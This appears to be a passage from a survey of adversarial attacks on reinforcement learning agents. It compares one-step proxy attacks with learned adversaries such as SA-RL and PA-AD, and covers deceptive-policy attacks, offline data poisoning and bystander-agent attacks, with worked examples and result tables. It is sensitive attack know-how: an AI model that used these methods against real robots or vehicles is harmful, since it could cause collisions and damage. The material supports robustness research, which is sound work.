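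| Learned target and timing | 2.5 | 96% | 13.5 | 15.7 |

Learning when to attack cut the number of attacked steps by a factor of seven with almost no reduction in collisions. The random attack reduced the victim's reward nearly as much, partly by slowing the car, but caused half as many collisions. Return was therefore a poor measure of danger in this task, even if an attacker could estimate it accurately. Fan and colleagues did not compare their timing with a preference score or an action-value gap. They describe the attacker as having no access to the victim's gradients, although their perturbation methods require gradients from the victim or a stand-in.

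A tight limit on attacks makes such an adversary hard to train, because it can try so few. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, first train an "expert" to imitate successful earlier attacks. They then penalise the new adversary for departing from the expert, and relax the penalty as the adversary improves. With at most four attacks per episode, the expert alone caused collisions in 51 per cent of left turns and 16 per cent of motorway merges. They report that guidance raised the collision rate by more than 10 per cent over unguided training. The adversary again learned from collisions, not from the victim's reward, and trained for 512,000 steps against victims that had trained for 14,000.

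Attackers who corrupt training data also have to allocate a limited budget, but a different proxy suits them. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) targets agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. Its attack gives each recorded step a share of the budget in proportion to its temporal-difference error, which is the Bellman error measured on that one step. Computing this error requires the recorded rewards. On a walking task, one agent scored 2,129 when the attacker corrupted random samples, 929 when it picked those with large errors, and 681 with the proportional budget. A large error marks a sample that will change what the agent learns, but it doesn't show that a trained agent would lose much by acting badly at that step.

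Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that a few states matter far more than the rest, in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker is another agent in the environment, such as a sumo opponent, and does not alter observations. To find critical states, they trained a separate network that decides in each state whether to replace the victim's action with a random one. They trained it to lower the victim's return while keeping the number of replacements within set limits, so this method requires the victim's rewards.

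Jiang and colleagues then tested the selected states against an equal number chosen at random, a control missing from the early Atari studies. Across six fighting, football and driving tasks, random actions raised the victim's failure rate by 3 to 6 percentage points in the random states and by 23 to 35 points in the selected states. In a simulated football task, the rate rose from 48 per cent to 51 per cent with random timing and to 83 per cent with selected timing. The actions were random in both cases, so the whole difference came from the choice of states. They did not report whether a preference score, a state-value or an action-value gap would have picked the same states.

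## What one-step proxies miss over a whole episode

The true action-value Qπ(s,a) is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and nobody interferes afterwards. An attacker who perturbs every observation keeps interfering, so Qπ overstates the return the agent will get. The overstatement can be much larger for some actions than for others, so an attacker who forces the action with the lowest Qπ may not do the most damage, even if every action-value is exact.

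### Action-values under continued attack

The recursive equation for the strongest attack, from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, uses Q̃(s,a), the expected return from action a when the attack continues. It differs from Qπ in one term:

Qπ(s,a) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Q̃(s,a) = E[r + γṼ(s′)].

V(s′) is the value of the next state if the attack stops, and Ṽ(s′) is its value if the strongest attack continues. Written out in full, the Bellman equation for the best attack on a fixed policy is

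Ṽ(s) = min over δ of Σₐ π(a|s+δ) · E[r + γṼ(s′)].

Ṽ appears on both sides of the equation, so the attacker can't find the best perturbation in one state without knowing how vulnerable the agent will be in the next. If the task has a fixed end, the attacker can work backwards from the agent's last decision, where Q̃ and Qπ are equal because there are no later attacks.

Suppose an agent has three actions, and the attacker can force any of them. A is the agent's usual choice and is worth 10 whatever the attacker does later. B ends the episode with a reward of 6. C earns nothing immediately and leads to a state worth 8 to an undisturbed agent but 0 to an agent under attack. Without discounting, the values are:

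| Action | If the attack stops (Qπ) | If the attack continues (Q̃) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 0 |

A one-step attacker forces B, which removes 4 from the agent's reward and ends the episode, so the attacker can't remove any more later. A far-sighted attacker forces C, which looks milder but removes 10.

The difference Qπ(s,a) − Q̃(s,a) is the further damage that later attacks can do after action a. Here it is 0 for A and B and 8 for C. If it were the same for every action, it would not change their ranking, so a one-step attacker with exact values would choose as well as a far-sighted one. This is nearly true in Pong at the end of a rally, because a new rally starts however the agent loses the point. In driving, by contrast, braking on an open road and turning on to a cliff road may delay a car by the same few seconds, but the attacker can then do far more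 harm on the cliff road.

The reversed policy improvement argument still guarantees that forcing actions with low exact values won't help the agent, but it doesn't show that forcing them does the most damage.

### One round of a longer calculation

*Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) describes earlier attacks as first-order approximations of the optimal attack, because they rely on the behaviour or action-values of an undisturbed agent. An attacker who wants to lower the total reward needs action-values that reflect how the agent behaves under attack.

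They make this precise by treating the attacker as a second reinforcement learning agent. Its "action" is the observation it shows the victim, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. For a victim that always responds to an observation in the same way, the attacker's value for showing s+δ in state s is

−Qχ(s, a′),

where a′ is the action the victim takes on seeing s+δ, and Qχ is the victim's action-value while the attack χ continues. If χ does nothing, Qχ is simply Qπ.

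One-step attacks are therefore the first round of policy iteration, a standard method for solving such problems. The attacker starts with no attack, measures the victim's action-values, and picks the perturbation in each state that leads the victim to the action with the lowest value. It then measures the action-values again with this attack running and uses them to pick new perturbations. No round makes the attack weaker, and if there are finitely many states and perturbations, the process ends at the strongest attack.

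In the example with B and C, suppose that the state after C contains the agent's last decision. In round one, the attacker forces B at the start and also learns to force the action with reward 0 in the state after C. When it measures the action-values again, C is worth 0 and B is still worth 6, so in round two it switches to C. An attacker who uses the victim's ordinary action-values stops after round one. One who trains a critic, as in the Robust Sarsa attack, could run more rounds by recording new episodes with the attack on and retraining the critic.

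Russo and Proutiere train an attacking network in a similar way, using DDPG. In one version, a critic estimates the victim's action-values under the current attack, and the gradient runs back from the critic through the victim's policy to the attacking network. The critic takes the victim's action as input instead of the perturbed observation, which makes the values much easier to estimate when observations are images and actions are few. To train this way, the attacker must see states, rewards and the victim's actions. For Pong, Russo and Proutiere suggest replacing the screen with the positions of the ball and the two paddles to reduce the search space. They report that their attacks outperformed gradient attacks on small control tasks and Pong.

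Russo and Proutiere also use the action probabilities while training the attacking network. The network learns by trying out perturbations, some of which point towards the victim's least likely action instead of in a random direction. This speeds up learning but biases the search, so the attacker does it only some of the time. The attacker uses the proxy only to pick perturbations to try, then uses the rewards that follow to choose which ones to keep.

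### Traps for one-step targets

Sun and colleagues sort the common one-step attacks into four types and prove that none of them is guaranteed to find the strongest attack. Their counterexample for attacks that lower the probability of the best action involves two decisions in a row.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork. One path ends the episode safely with a reward of 6. The other leads to a bridge, where a safe crossing earns 10 and a fall earns 0. The robot heads for the bridge with probability 0.9 and crosses it safely with probability 0.9. The expected reward at the bridge is therefore 9, and the robot's expected return from the fork is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7. At both the fork and the bridge, the attacker can set the probability of the robot's usual action anywhere between 0.1 and 0.99.

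On the bridge, the attacker does best by lowering the probability of a safe crossing to 0.1, which makes the bridge worth 1. The table shows what the attacker achieves with different perturbations at the fork.

| Attack at the fork | Probability of heading for the bridge | Expected return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Away from the usual action | 0.10 | 5.50 |
| None | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Towards the usual action | 0.99 | 1.05 |

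An attacker who pushes the robot away from its usual action at both places leaves it with a reward of 5.5. The attacker would have done much better to leave the fork alone, because the perturbation there steers the robot onto the safe path, where the second perturbation loses most of its effect.

The other proxies lead to the same mistake. The safe path has the lower action-value (6 compared with 9), it is the less likely action, and moving towards it changes the robot's action distribution the most. For any victim policy, not only one with these probabilities, Sun and colleagues can choose rewards for which this attack is not the best one.

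Their counterexample for attacks that aim at the worst action has no safe exit, so the attacker can do harm on both branches. Suppose the robot's alternative to the bridge is a road that gives a reward of 7 if it drives well and 5 if it drives badly, and it drives well with probability 0.9. Undisturbed, the bridge is worth 9 and the road 6.8, so the attacker aims for the road. Under attack, however, the bridge is worth 1 and the road 5.2, so the attacker has chosen the branch where mistakes reduce the reward less.

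One possible fix is to define the worst action by what would follow if the agent then behaved as badly as possible. Sun and colleagues show that this isn't enough either, even with a single decision among three actions. If the actions are worth 10, 5 and 0, two perturbations might both raise the probability of the worst action to 0.4, with one leaving the other 0.6 on the best action and the other leaving it on the middle one. The expected values are 6 and 3, but an attacker who looks only at the probability of the worst action can't distinguish the two perturbations.

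### Learning the attack from whole episodes

An attacker can learn by trial and error which perturbations lower the victim's total reward, instead of relying on action-values estimated in advance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to do this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The network takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, which the attacker trims to fit the budget. The victim then acts, and whenever it receives reward r, the network receives −r. The victim can be treated as part of the network's environment, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the network. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's weights or gradients.

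In theory, the best network for this task is the strongest possible attack, but training rarely finds it, so the researchers put "optimal" in quotation marks. Sun and colleagues call the method SA-RL.

In one small grid, such an adversary defeats an agent that has learned a perfect route to a target worth +1. The agent receives −1 each time it enters a trap. The adversary can only make the agent believe that it is in a neighbouring cell, but this is enough to send it into a trap repeatedly and keep it from ever reaching the target. If later rewards count in full, the agent's total reward falls without limit. The agent uses a table of values rather than a neural network, so network errors can't be the cause.

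On the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues found that Robust Sarsa made the victim stop moving and earn a positive reward less than a tenth of its usual one. The learned adversary made it run backwards and earn a large negative reward. One would expect this difference from how the two attacks learn. Robust Sarsa's critic learns from episodes in which the robot runs forwards, so it has little information about how to make a stationary robot run backwards, whereas the learned adversary practises on robots that it has already stopped.

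SA-RL becomes hard to train when observations are images. For the Atari agents that Huang and colleagues attacked, the network would have to choose 28,224 numbers at every step and find out by trial and error which of them matter. Sun and colleagues' attack, PA-AD, avoids this by splitting the job between a "director", which learns, and an "actor", which only searches for perturbations and is not the actor network of an actor-critic agent. Each step goes as follows:

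1. The director reads the true state and chooses what the victim should do. For a victim that always takes its preferred action, the director names a target action. For a victim that draws its actions at random, it names a direction in which to shift the probabilities.
2. The actor looks for the perturbation within the budget that pushes the victim furthest that way. For a target action, it maximises the probability of the target minus the highest probability of any other action.
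3. The victim acts on the perturbed observation and receives r.
4. The director receives −r and updates its policy.

The director chooses among at most 18 actions in an Atari game, so it has far less to learn than SA-RL. Sun and colleagues prove that splitting the attack between the director and the actor still produces the strongest attack if the director learns the best policy and the actor's search is exact. However, their actor took only one gradient sign step, so its search was far from exact.

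PA-AD is closely related to the attacks that use action-values. Like an attacker who aims for the lowest Q̂, it picks a target action and then looks for a perturbation. The main difference is that PA-AD's director chooses the target based on what happened in earlier attacked episodes.

### Proxies and learned adversaries side by side

Sun and colleagues compared both learned adversaries with one-step attacks on ordinary Atari agents, over 1,000 episodes each. The table shows the most damaging one-step attack for each agent. For all but two agents, this was the momentum version of the attack on the top action's probability. The exceptions were the DQN agent in RoadRunner, where it was the attack towards the lowest action-value, and the A2C agent in Seaquest, where it was MAD.

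| Agent and game | No attack | Best one-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN, Boxing | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN, Pong | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| DQN, Alien | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| DQN, Tutankham | 227 | 26 | 202 | 0 |
| A2C, Breakout | 356 | 74 | 353 | 44 |
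| A2C, Seaquest | 1,752 | 46 | 1,752 | 4 |
| A2C, Pong | 20 | −11 | 20 | −13 |
| A2C, Alien | 1,615 | 940 | 1,661 | 507 |
| A2C, Tutankham | 258 | 134 | 260 | 71 |
| A2C, RoadRunner | 34,367 | 5,410 | 36,550 | 2,773 |

PA-AD left the lowest score in every row, although its lead over the best one-step attack on the DQN agent in Seaquest is small and could be due to chance. SA-RL had the same number of training steps as PA-AD, but it mostly lowered scores only about as much as random noise did. So an attack that is optimal in theory can do far less damage than a crude proxy if the attacker can't train it properly.

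The one-step attacks were surprisingly effective. The momentum attack alone did between 57 and almost 100 per cent of PA-AD's damage, with a median of 88 per cent, and it needed no rewards or training. Planning added the most damage in Alien and Boxing.

The simulated robots have much smaller observations, between 11 and 111 numbers, and SA-RL was a serious competitor on them. These are average rewards for ordinary PPO agents over 50 episodes.

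| Task | Numbers in an observation | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Robust Sarsa, the strongest one-step attack in all four tasks, did between 66 and 89 per cent of the damage that PA-AD did. SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD in HalfCheetah but far less in Ant, where the perturbation it had to choose had the most dimensions.

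Against defended agents, one-step attacks did much worse by comparison. In eleven of Sun and colleagues' twelve combinations of defence and task, the best one-step attack did at most about 54 per cent of PA-AD's damage, and in one it did only 11 per cent. The gap was generally widest in Walker:

| Defence (Walker) | No attack | Best one-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
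| Penalty on changes in the action | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Training against SA-RL | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Training against PA-AD | 4,178 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |

PA-AD removed 46 per cent of the last agent's reward, even though the agent had trained against it, while one-step attacks removed only 5 per cent. A developer who tested the agent only with one-step attacks would therefore underestimate how much reward an attacker could remove. The likely reason for the gap is that these defences limit the damage an attacker can do at any single step, so serious damage requires a series of small pushes towards a state where the agent is vulnerable. An attacker who follows a one-step proxy has no reason to start such a series.

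Learned adversaries don't always do the most damage. PA-AD did less damage than SA-RL on one defended Hopper agent, and less than CIVA, which lowers the critic's predicted return, in Wang and colleagues' 2026 tests on DreamerV3. Sun and colleagues had an interest in PA-AD's success, and their results date from 2021. Each result for a learned adversary reflects only the attack found in one training run, so a stronger attack may always exist.

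### What a learned adversary costs

SA-RL and PA-AD need the victim's rewards only during training, so an attacker with a copy of the victim and a simulator can train either attack in advance, as with Robust Sarsa.

Robust Sarsa's critic is easier to train than a learned adversary, though, because it can learn from recordings of the victim's normal operation. A learned adversary has to attack the victim repeatedly, and most of its early attempts will be poor. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but on a real robot or a live service, someone would probably notice the attacks long before training was complete.

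An attacker can learn from a reward of its own instead of trying to minimise the victim's return. Russo and Proutiere point out that it needs to observe only the quantities from which it builds that reward. An attacker that wants to drive a system into particular bad states can learn from the states alone, and one that wants to waste a machine's energy can use the size of the machine's actions.

### Imitating the worst possible agent

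Another approach avoids practising on the victim. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from the assumption behind attacks that use the victim's action-values, which is that the agent's action-values under attack are close to its normal ones. They consider this too pessimistic about the attack, since a successful attack leaves the agent behaving more like the worst possible agent than like its usual self. Their own attack assumes the opposite extreme, and it has two stages:

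1. Train a new agent, the "deceptive" policy, in the same environment with the reward reversed, so that it learns to do as badly as possible. The victim plays no part in this.
2. At each step of the real attack, look up what the deceptive agent would do in the true state, and use projected gradient descent to find a perturbation that brings the victim's action probabilities as close to that as possible, measured by the KL divergence.

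The second stage works one step at a time, but the deceptive agent has already done the planning. In the example with B and C, the deceptive agent would have learned that C leads to 0, so the attacker would force C.

The attack can also leave the victim unperturbed when that is best. Qiaoben and colleagues describe a grid in which the routes to the reward and to the penalty pass through the same cell and leave it in the same direction. An attack that always pushes the victim away from its usual action would perturb it in this cell, though the best attack would not. The deceptive agent makes the same move as the victim there, so the victim imitates it without any perturbation.

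How well this works depends on the budget. Let Q⁻(s,a) be the expected return when the agent takes action a and then acts as badly as possible. Then

Q⁻(s,a) ≤ Q̃(s,a) ≤ Qπ(s,a).

Q̃ is at most Qπ because the attacker can always do nothing, and at least Q⁻ because no attack can make an agent do worse than the worst possible agent. With a tiny budget, Q̃ is close to Qπ, so the victim's own action-values are the better guide. With a budget large enough to force any action in any state, Q̃ equals Q⁻.

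Between these extremes, imitating the deceptive agent can weaken the attack. Suppose the state after C contains an action worth −50, but no perturbation within the budget can make the victim take it, so the victim collects its usual 8 there. The deceptive agent chooses C because of the −50. The attacker copies it and removes 2, when B would have removed 4. Qiaoben and colleagues prove that their attack beats a rival, but the guarantee holds only if the perturbations bring the victim's probabilities close enough to those of the deceptive agent.

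They tested the attack on PPO agents that Zhang and colleagues had released with SA-RL. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes.

| Task | No attack | Best one-step attack | SA-RL | Two-stage attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 5,861 | 413 | −493 | −841 |
| Hopper | 3,290 | 1,833 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 4,491 | 902 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,102 | 339 | −658 | −315 |

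The two-stage attack beat every one-step attack in all four tasks and SA-RL in three. No attack could beat SA-RL if its training found the best network, so the training must have fallen short in those three tasks. Results also depend heavily on tuning. Robust Sarsa left the Hopper agent with a reward of 2,808 in these tests, about the same as random noise did, but with 794 in Sun and colleagues' tests on a similar agent at nearly the same budget.

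On Atari games, Qiaoben and colleagues compared their two-stage attack only with one-step attacks, over five episodes each. Against DQN agents, it lowered the score from 509 to 0 in Space Invaders and from 2,252 to 7 in BeamRider, while the best one-step attacks lowered the scores to 80 and 134. The budgets were large enough that random noise alone more than halved both scores. Assuming the worst should work best at such budgets, although the researchers report that their attack also did best at most of the other budgets they tried. When its search used one gradient step instead of ten, the two-stage attack lowered the BeamRider score only to 308, and the critic-based attack lowered it further.

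In Atari, the deceptive agents trained for 1 million steps, compared with 10 million for the DQN victims and 40 million for the A2C victims. An attacker could reuse a deceptive agent against any victim that plays the same game. But the attacker needs access to the environment and its reward for the first stage, and to the victim's gradients for the second. Qiaoben and colleagues suggest that expert knowledge could replace the reward. For example, someone who knows that driving off the road is disastrous could write the deceptive policy by hand.

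### Practising without the reward

An attacker who can practise on the victim but never sees a reward could use the victim's action-values as a substitute. Rewarding the adversary for a low Q̂ at every step would be a mistake, because each action-value already includes all later rewards, and adding them up would count the same rewards many times. The estimated loss at each step,

V̂(s) − Q̂(s,a′),

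does not have this problem. By the performance difference formula, the discounted sum of the true losses along an attacked episode is, on average, exactly the return that the attack removes. An adversary that learns to maximise this sum would therefore find the strongest attack if the estimates were exact.

In the example, forcing B scores 10 − 6 = 4. Forcing C scores 10 − 8 = 2 at first and another 8 in the next state, where the attack reduces the agent's value from 8 to 0. The total is 10, so the adversary learns to plan ahead and prefer C, even though it uses the same numbers as the one-step attacker, which chose B.

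Training an adversary on estimated losses over a whole episode would be riskier than a one-step attack, because errors in the estimates can add up. An adversary trained for long enough will also find states where the network wrongly predicts large losses and steer the victim towards them. Attacked agents end up in unfamiliar situations, where such errors are most likely.

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the missing reward with evidence of failure. Their attacker controls bystanders in a shared environment, such as neutral soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft II or other cars on a simulated motorway, rather than altering observations. The bystanders learn to move in ways that make the victims fail. The researchers mention in passing that their objective relies on estimates of part of the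 victim's action-values, but the reward they define contains no such estimates.

The attacker's reward comes from "failure paths", such as damage to the victims or delays to their task. The attacker sees only part of the environment during an episode and learns the outcome at the end. A network with memory uses the bystanders' observations to score each step. Training adjusts the scores until their sum matches the outcome, which is zero if the victims succeeded and a large number if they failed. The scores then guide the attacker at every step, not just at the end of the episode.

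The victims' win rate fell from 95 to 8 per cent in a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight, and from 100 to 12 per cent in the motorway task. In the battle, the learned scores lowered the win rate by about 80 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a traditional reward design. Peng and colleagues needed 2 million training episodes there, while the traditional design needed 18 million.

An attacker that alters observations could use the same kind of reward, because a learned adversary needs only a number at each step, from any source. It would still have to recognise failure when it happened and train for a very large number of episodes, neither of which is needed to lower the probability of the victim's preferred action.
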